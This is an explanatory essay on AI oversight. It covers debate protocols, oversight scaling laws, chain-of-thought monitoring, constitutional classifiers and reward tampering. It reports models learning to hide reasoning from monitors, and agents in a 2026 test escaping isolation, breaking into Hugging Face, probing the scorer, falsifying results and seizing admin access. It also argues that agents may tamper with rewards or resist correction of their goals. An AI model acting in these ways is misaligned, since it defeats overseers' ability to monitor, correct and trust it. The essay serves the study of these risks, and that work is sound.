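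A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half, and after about 30 splits they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to add some counts and test whether that one number is prime. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

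The theorem assumes that the judge decides the small final questions correctly and that both debaters play perfectly, with as much computing power as they need. The evidence must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Whether debate works on real questions depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as something to test case by case.

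"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. This was an easy case because the debaters couldn't misreport a pixel's value.

Results with language are more mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to debate made judges more accurate. It also discusses earlier experiments in which people judged debates about short stories, with conflicting results on whether debate helps. The experiment with the better result had longer debates, and its judges could ask questions but could not read any of the story. Debate may therefore help most when the judge knows much less than the debaters, as a small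 goal system would.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate has a known weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. A quick test shows Bob that it isn't, but doesn't reveal its factors, which could take centuries to find. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range but not which, so he will probably challenge one she is right about and lose the debate.

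*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, this would mean documentation that explains every part of the code.

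A later method, *prover-estimator debate*, keeps the arguments short and gives the two models different jobs (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*).

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, and states whether it is too high or too low.
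4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover, Alice, gains reward for identifying real errors in the estimator's probabilities and loses reward for false accusations. In the example with ten ranges, Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw, because he can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 points and she earns little.

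An honest prover can still win if it can answer every subclaim that comes up and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if doubts of at most ε about each subclaim create a doubt of at most ρε about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. Reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of those studies, so ρ is 4, and a 1 percent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 percent doubt about the majority. But if a conclusion needs all of 100 steps to hold, ρ is 100, and a 1 percent doubt about each step could leave no confidence in the conclusion.

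Many real tasks look more like the 100 steps than the drug studies. One wrong line can break a program. In such cases the method rejects the argument even if it is correct, so the goal system loses some good plans but doesn't accept bad ones. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly in deep debates. If the last round is worth at most 1 point, the guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the reward is 1/4,096 of a point. In the theorem, the computation the estimator may need grows with the inverse square of such margins, so each further level multiplies that computation by at least 16.

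These are mathematical results, and an earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. The theorem also treats human judgment as the truth, so if people consistently make the same mistake, debaters can learn to win by exploiting it.

### How oversight changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", usually a stronger model. From the results they gave each model two ratings per game, one for each role. The chance that the Guard wins is

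P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings. With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time, and if the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one time in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They propose that skill at a game stays flat below some level of general ability, where a model can't play at all, then rises in a straight line and flattens again once more ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed all three stretches. For the four oversight games, they estimated the chance of success when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

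| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which of two debaters is right | helps judges, not debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | five villagers find a hidden enemy among the players | helps both, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden fault in a program | helps both, the Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep a fictional AI from escaping | helps the Guard only | 9.4% |

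Debate does best, but its 51.7 percent is barely better than the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the code game, the Houdini gains more from ability than the Guard does, but stronger models won more often mainly because their faulty programs more often worked as intended. Once a program worked, a stronger model was no more likely to get it past the Guard. This weakens the case for seeing the code game as the most worrying one for growing planners.

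These percentages already include help from intermediate models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage against a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in either role. If the final Houdini is 800 points above the first Guard in general ability, oversight in one step succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two steps of 400 points succeed 25 percent of the time, and four steps of 200 points succeed 33 percent of the time. With eight steps, the success rate falls to 27 percent because there are more chances to fail.

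This calculation assumes that a model which loses to its Guard then becomes a trustworthy Guard itself. That is a large assumption, because catching a model in a game doesn't change its goals. Engels and colleagues also told their models to act as opponents, and role-playing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The ranking of the games is probably more informative than the percentages. It suggests developers should choose forms of oversight in which ability helps the checker more than the planner.

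Even a small chance of failure adds up if one failure would be permanent. With a 1 percent chance of failure each month, the probability of still having control falls to one half after 69 months, just under six years.

### Reading a larger model's reasoning

A planner is easier to check if its reasons are visible. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or use a tool. Suppose the delivery robot lifts a parcel off a shelf and puts it back. Its actions alone don't show whether it was straightening the parcel or collecting a second reward. If its chain of thought mentions making the sensor click again, even a small monitor can distinguish the two.

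*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already monitors reasoning to detect cheating and other misbehaviour. It calls a model *monitorable* if a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from its reasoning. The prediction can fail because the model leaves out relevant information or puts it in a form that the monitor can't interpret. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers can skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor can supply it.

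*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this opportunity might not last. Older training methods relied on text that people wrote or judged, which kept models' writing readable. Newer training mostly rewards correct final answers, whether or not the reasoning is readable. Training the reasoning itself to look good could be worse, because the reasoning might stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.

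For a while, models seemed unable to disguise their reasoning even when told to. OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* in March 2026. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could deliberately control only 0.3 percent of its chains of thought when they were 10,000 characters long. By September, according to Forkast, the rate was 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The first figure may come from a harder version of the test, but the other two show a large increase within one generation.

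OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Gizmodo quotes the card's finding that just telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The planner's output can then depend on whether it has been told that the goal system is monitoring it.

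At the same time, Astra seems to behave better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This alone is hard to interpret, because a model that reveals less to its monitors would also receive fewer flags. But OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests in which Astra respected security boundaries more often, and the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which Astra was asked to evade monitoring.

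This is a bad sign for the third test, whether control survives as the planner grows, but growth may not be the direct cause. Forkast attributes Astra's less readable reasoning to its design, which does more of the computation inside the network instead of in text. If that is right, developers could choose a different design, though the resulting model might be less capable.

Training can also make a model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep in its reasoning the information that distinguishes one possible output from another. Across three tests, this helped both monitors that read the model's reasoning and probes that read its internal activity to predict its safety-related behaviour. The method doesn't specify in advance what the monitors will look for, which is useful for a goal system that can't foresee every kind of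 misbehaviour.

Monitorability is hard to measure. Guan and colleagues tested whether models deliberately give wrong answers. Monitorability appeared to drop during one long training run because the model had almost stopped giving wrong answers on purpose. Most of those that remained were ordinary mistakes, so the reasoning behind them contained no bad intention for a monitor to find. After the researchers corrected the method, too few deliberate wrong answers remained to report a result.

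### Classifiers that block answers

The best-documented checkers in commercial use have a much narrower task. Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* screen conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about what is allowed. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making banned chemicals.

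Anthropic reports that the first version of its classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute the system needs by checking in two stages. In one version, a small classifier reads every conversation and passes about 10 percent of them to a larger classifier that uses three times as much compute. If the small classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for sending everything to the larger one. The larger classifier was based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and guarded the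 much bigger Claude Opus 4.

The final version starts with a linear probe, an even smaller checker that reads activity the guarded model already produces. With the probe, the system adds only about 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model, and it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests during a month of real use. The researchers also paid people to attack each version, and counted an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

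| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | about 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | about 9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | about 9 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | about 5 |

With so few failures, the differences among the last three versions could be chance. Reading both sides of a conversation probably does help, because an answer can look harmless without the question. No tester got the final version to answer all eight questions in full, although experts outside the paid programme had done so with the two-stage version without a probe.

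These results show that a small checker can guard a much larger model with little compute when people can write down what to look for. They don't show that it can guard against the model itself, because the opponent in these tests was a human user. The probe reads the guarded model's internal activity rather than relying on what the model says, but further training of the model could change what those readings mean.

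### Most alarms are false when misbehaviour is rare

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags a run. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in 100 of 10 million runs. A monitor catches 90 percent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. A second, more careful monitor then checks every run the first one flagged. It also catches 90 percent of the bad runs it sees, and it wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the rest.

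| | Runs | Flagged by the first monitor | Still flagged by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 | about 100 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the first monitor's alarms are real. Adding the second monitor raises that to 45 percent and cuts the number of cases people have to read from 10,090 to about 181. But 19 bad runs get through, nearly twice as many as with the first monitor alone. The second monitor, like an extra reward model in an ensemble, helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

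Very low alarm rates are possible. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real run triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, so people can read every alert.

A low alarm rate doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own, which is encouraging. But employees could report only what they noticed, and the cases they were most likely to miss are the subtle ones that a monitor would also miss.

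### Removing options and ranking them

A *veto* removes options, whereas a goal ranks them. Suppose a planner ranks satay first, then curry, then soup. A checker that blocks peanuts removes the satay, so the planner serves curry. If the person would have preferred soup, the checker can get it served only by blocking the curry as well. A checker also can't produce a good dinner if the planner never proposes one.

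The veto limits what the planner does but doesn't change its goal, so it doesn't steer the planner. This is often enough to prevent a few specific harms. It works less well when the planner's goal keeps favoring plans the checker forbids, because the planner may submit many bad plans, whereas one with a better goal would rarely submit any. If a checker catches 90 percent of bad plans and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten different bad plans gets through is 65 percent.

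Avoiding a monitor's veto can also become a goal in training. If developers lower a model's reward each time a monitor raises an alarm, training favours whatever avoids alarms, including misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect. The monitor then has the same problem as a reward model whose scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Guan and colleagues explain that this is why OpenAI aims not to put strong training pressure directly on its models' reasoning. If a monitor has no influence on training, the planner is under less pressure to learn the monitor's blind spots, but the monitor also can't improve the planner's goals.

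Debate takes the opposite approach, because its verdicts are meant to be used as rewards. The opponent trains alongside the planner, so it can learn to expose new tricks as they appear, but the human judge doesn't improve in the same way. Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to judge most debates instead of the human, and expect that it could be less capable than the debaters. This model would need little enough compute to judge every debate, but it would be another fixed judge that both debaters would learn to satisfy.

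## What happens when the planner can change its own goals or score

With enough access, a planner could change the judge that scores it instead of learning to satisfy it. If the delivery robot could edit its reward file, it could raise the +10 for each parcel to +1,000, or award itself points for standing still. It isn't obvious that it would. One argument is that a capable planner would guard the file, and another is that it would take the file over.

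### Guarding the goal

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all rational systems will protect their goals from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants to rewrite the file so that the robot waters the office plants instead. The robot expects to deliver 50 parcels tomorrow if the file stays as it is, and none if it changes. Under the present rule, that is 500 points against 0, since watering plants earns nothing. The robot also gains nothing by raising its reward to +1,000 per parcel, because the edit wouldn't make it deliver more parcels and each one is still worth 10 points under the present rule.

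Omohundro also expects such systems to protect their measurements. A sensor that registers a delivery when no parcel has arrived does not help a robot whose goal is to get parcels delivered.

There are exceptions, because a system can sometimes serve its present goal better by agreeing to change it. According to *Rational agents have universal drives*, a system that has become very poor might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather give up some of its goals than be destroyed.

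A planner like this will protect the owner's rule from changes by anyone, including itself. This is a great help if the owner wrote the rule correctly, but if the owner made a mistake, the planner has just as much reason to stop the owner from fixing it.

### Taking over the score

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a very different conclusion about agents that have to learn what their goal is. Suppose nobody gives the delivery robot the rule about parcels. It receives only a stream of numbers and has to work out what produces the high ones. The goal could be to get parcels onto shelves, or it could be to receive the number itself. Every delivery so far fits both hypotheses, because a +10 followed each one, and no observation can refute the second.

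The robot can test the second hypothesis by sending itself a number without delivering anything. Suppose it gives this hypothesis a 10 percent chance of being right. The test takes five minutes, which loses the robot 5 points, and control of the signal would be worth 10,000. The expected gain is 0.1 × 10,000 − 5 = 995 points, so a good planner runs the test. If the test works, the robot no longer has a reason to deliver parcels, but it has a strong reason to stop anyone from disconnecting it. In an essay for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

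Their argument depends on several assumptions, and critics mostly dispute the assumption that trained systems pursue reward at all. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection. Reward changes a policy during training, but the policy need not represent reward. The robot that learned to go to blue nameplates has no goal involving the file, even though the file shaped its training. If it protected anything, it would protect its access to blue nameplates.

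### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simple grid to find out which agent designs lead to which behaviour. The agent pushes objects into a goal area and, at every step, earns a reward based on the objects there. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward rule mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the rule. The agent can also change the rule by stepping on certain squares.

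With one diamond and two rocks, the main plans earn these points per step once the objects are in place:

| Plan | Points the agent will receive | Points by its present rule | Points by the rule the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and bring both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Accept the correction and bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Change the rule to reward both, and bring everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

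An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the points it will receive, so it changes the rule and brings everything, as Cohen and colleagues would expect. A planner that judges the future by its present rule, as Omohundro's does, never tampers with the rule. But it avoids the user and brings the rocks, so it never does what the user wants.

Everitt and colleagues describe a variant of the second planner that can be corrected. It plans as though its present rule will govern all its later moves, even when that is false. It therefore has no incentive to edit the rule or avoid the user. It sets off to fetch rocks, the user corrects it on the way, and it brings the diamond instead. However, it also has no incentive to protect the rule from accidents or from a stranger who wants to change it.

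Another design has the intended rule as its goal from the start and treats the user's corrections as evidence about that rule. If this agent trusts the user, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then fetches the diamond. Because it seeks information about the rule, it might question the user more forcefully than the user would like. It may also ignore a correction that it judges uninformative. That judgment depends on assumptions about the user's behaviour, which the designer has to supply and the agent can't check against experience because it never observes the intended reward.

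The good results also assume that nothing outside the agent responds to the rule itself. Suppose other companies will only deal with robots whose rule rewards keeping promises. A robot might then rewrite its rule to win their business, even if it had no other reason to change it.

Everitt and colleagues prefer these designs to protecting the rule from changes, because they expect a capable enough agent to get around most defences. But their designs require someone to choose which column of the table the planner maximizes, and nobody can make that choice directly for a large language model. Its developers choose the training, which may produce a model that pursues a high score, the task itself, or something else that was correlated with both during training.

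### Fooling the sensor

A planner can falsify what the rule measures without changing the rule. In a second version of the grid, the agent has a camera and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds over the lens. The agent then earns reward for diamonds that don't exist. Judging the future by the present rule doesn't help, because the present rule rewards whatever the camera shows.

One remedy is to base the reward on what the planner believes rather than what the camera shows. The planner put the pictures there, so its world model should still show no diamonds in the goal area. But the goal system then has to interpret that world model correctly. If it misreads some beliefs as meaning that diamonds are present, the planner may come to hold those beliefs. Interpreting the world model will be hard for a small goal system that knows much less than its planner. In Byrnes's model, learned predictors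 do the interpreting for the brainstem.

### Rats and people with electrodes

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. In later experiments, some starving rats kept pressing the lever instead of eating. Everitt and colleagues count this as a real case of tampering with reward. The rats had no way to reach their own goal system until the researchers gave them one.

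In one of a few human cases, described by Russell Portenoy and colleagues in 1986, a woman had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain. She stimulated herself for much of the day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. She could see that the stimulation was ruining her life, and she sometimes asked her family to limit her access to it, but she soon demanded it back.

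Most people who hear about such cases don't try to get an electrode implanted. Cost and fear explain some of this, but Byrnes's model suggests a further reason. Forecasts learned from experience guide plans, and reading about an electrode doesn't produce the reaction that the electrode itself would. Byrnes makes a similar point about AI in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, noting that he isn't trying to get heroin, although it would presumably feel very good.

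Suppose a person's forecast for the idea of having the electrode is −2, because it brings to mind surgery and a neglected family, so the person rejects it. If someone switched the current on anyway, the brainstem might react with +20. With a learning rate of 0.25, that one press would raise the forecast to −2 + 0.25 × (20 − (−2)) = 3.5, and the idea would become attractive. These numbers are invented, but they show how both arguments could apply to the same person, who guards existing values before the first press and may pursue the signal afterward.

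An AI in training is more at risk of tampering with its own reward than a person reading about electrodes, because it tries huge numbers of actions and training reinforces whatever scores well. If an action happens to raise the score by tampering with it, training reinforces that action even if the AI didn't foresee the benefit.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and many broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study why the agents did this. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning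 and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators looked at the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted access to the program that scored the test, or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. About 60 percent mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough, because AI models sorted the reasoning and the investigators had no time to check the results in detail.

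OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The difference matters because an agent that steals an answer is cheating on the task, while one that studies the scorer in order to trick it is targeting the goal system. Both accounts also describe agents trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsified results in about 7 percent of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

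Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and a few held back. The investigators found at most six cases in about 1,300 transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. The agents were targeting the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

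This looks a lot like the planner that Cohen and colleagues describe, except that some agents deliberately wrecked their own chance of passing to learn something that would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't normally do that. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but one with a large budget left also considered giving up its own attempt for the team.

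An agent also doesn't receive its score on a test like this as a reward, the way Olds and Milner's rats received the current. The agents behaved as though passing mattered, and OpenAI thinks they learned this in training. In one case, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the training runs behind the main model in the incident. A goal system that rewards cheating in training plays, in effect, the same role as the current. OpenAI found this pattern in old records, though, and didn't report training the same model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

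Agents also tried to tamper with the test. From July 9, some tried to replace a program they were supposed to break into with a version they controlled, which would have let them complete the task. OpenAI found no evidence that the replacement ever ran. On July 19, agents gained administrator-level control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. Their motive for this is less clear, because Wijk and colleagues studied events only up to July 13.

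OpenAI also reran the test with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. So a fairly small change to a model's surroundings can greatly affect its behaviour, even if the model has learned to cheat. But OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the experiments don't separate their effects. Even after a hundredfold drop, some break-ins would still occur if a company ran enough agents.

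The incident doesn't test Omohundro's argument, since nobody was trying to change the agents' goals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have escaped isolation to cheat on tasks. It also reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate which motives led to such cases and how training produced those motives.

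### A goal module that nothing can change

An obvious way to prevent tampering is to make the goal system impossible to alter. Yann LeCun proposed this in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His design has a small, hard-wired module, the *intrinsic cost*, that produces a single number measuring the system's discomfort. Pain or an empty battery raises the number, and the company of happy people might lower it. LeCun wants neither learning nor outsiders to be able to change this module, so that the system doesn't drift towards bad behaviour. A second module, the *critic*, learns to predict future discomfort. The planner simulates different courses of action and picks the one with the lowest expected discomfort.

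LeCun has since promoted this approach as "objective-driven AI", and in 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds world models. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a system from his team at Meta, chooses a robot arm's movements by predicting their results and comparing those results with a picture of the desired outcome. This demonstrates planning by cost well, but a person supplies the picture each time, so it doesn't show how a planner would behave under a fixed set of drives.

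Byrnes accepts much of the design but doubts that anyone knows what to put in the module. A programmer could define hunger as a low battery, for example, but if the AI realises that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to make sure they can't refuse. Pain and curiosity cause similar problems. He argues that removing all three wouldn't solve this, because an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and even wanting to design a better solar cell gives it a reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

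Kindness is harder still. LeCun suggests that the AI could find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to turn this into a program. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each moment from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, someone is praising the robot, or anyone is in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the cost module.

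Suppose the AI straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they praise it constantly. This could get the highest scores for company, interaction, joy and praise, and the lowest for pain. A normal afternoon with a friend who is sometimes bored and rarely gives compliments would score much worse. Byrnes sees no strong reason in the design to expect that an AI wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

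Freezing the network keeps the cost module unchanged, but the AI can still change the module's inputs, as the agent in the grid did with its pictures of diamonds. The AI might discover that films of happy people raise its score, start making its own, and find that certain odd textures raise the score far more than any real person does.

Byrnes's other main objection is that the critic's cost estimate is only a guess when a plan is unlike anything the AI has done before. If the planner compares a million plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, it will tend to pick one whose cost the critic underestimates, much as a language model finds answers that its reward model scores too highly. The fixed module corrects the critic only after the AI has acted, which may be too late if the plan changes the world a lot.

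LeCun's design partly addresses this by letting the cost module also score future states that the world model predicts, so the AI doesn't rely on the critic for everything. This should work well for a robot about to touch something hot. It helps less with a plan that takes years, because the AI can't predict every step in detail and the critic has to estimate the rest. The cost module's score for a predicted state is also only as good as the planner's prediction.

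The module may also be less fixed than it sounds. LeCun allows a *configurator*, the part that sets up the other modules for each task, to adjust the intrinsic cost so that it drives different behaviour at different times. That seems necessary for a useful machine, but it gives a flexible part of the system some influence over the part meant to stay fixed. And if outsiders can't modify the module, an owner who finds a mistake in it has to build a new system.

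*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's design that might address some of these problems. Byrnes, who has spent years looking for a good cost function, thinks one probably exists, because human brains contain something like it and most people are kind at least some of the time.

### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

In his series *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, Byrnes describes two ways to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could learn and do most of what people can.

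He calls the first *controlled AGI*. Developers decide what the AI should want, such as to do what its supervisor asks or to design a solar cell without causing harm, and then try to make sure it wants exactly that. They need a way to attach value to the right learned idea, and preferably a way to check by looking inside the planner. They also need the AI to accept corrections, because their first attempt will probably contain errors. The grid planner that neither avoided the user nor edited its own rule would suit this route.

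The second is *social-instinct AGI*. Researchers would work out which innate drives make people care about one another and follow norms, and build similar drives into an AI. They might leave out jealousy and the desire for status. The AI would then form its own goals through experience, as a child does, so its developers wouldn't know those goals in advance. They would trust the process because a similar one has produced many decent people.

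That process has also produced cruel people, and an AI would have a different body and upbringing from any human. Small differences in the drives could matter a great deal, and nobody yet knows how human drives work. But this route needs less detailed control over what the AI ends up wanting. It also makes some use of goal protection, because an AI that cared about people would have a reason to keep caring, as Hinton expects of his superintelligent mothers.

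It would be a poor choice for developers who expect to make mistakes. Suppose they copied the instincts badly, and the AI came to care deeply about the few people who trained it and very little about anyone else. The AI would see nothing wrong with its values, and it might resist having them fixed for the same reason that a father would refuse a pill that made him love his children no more than the neighbours'.
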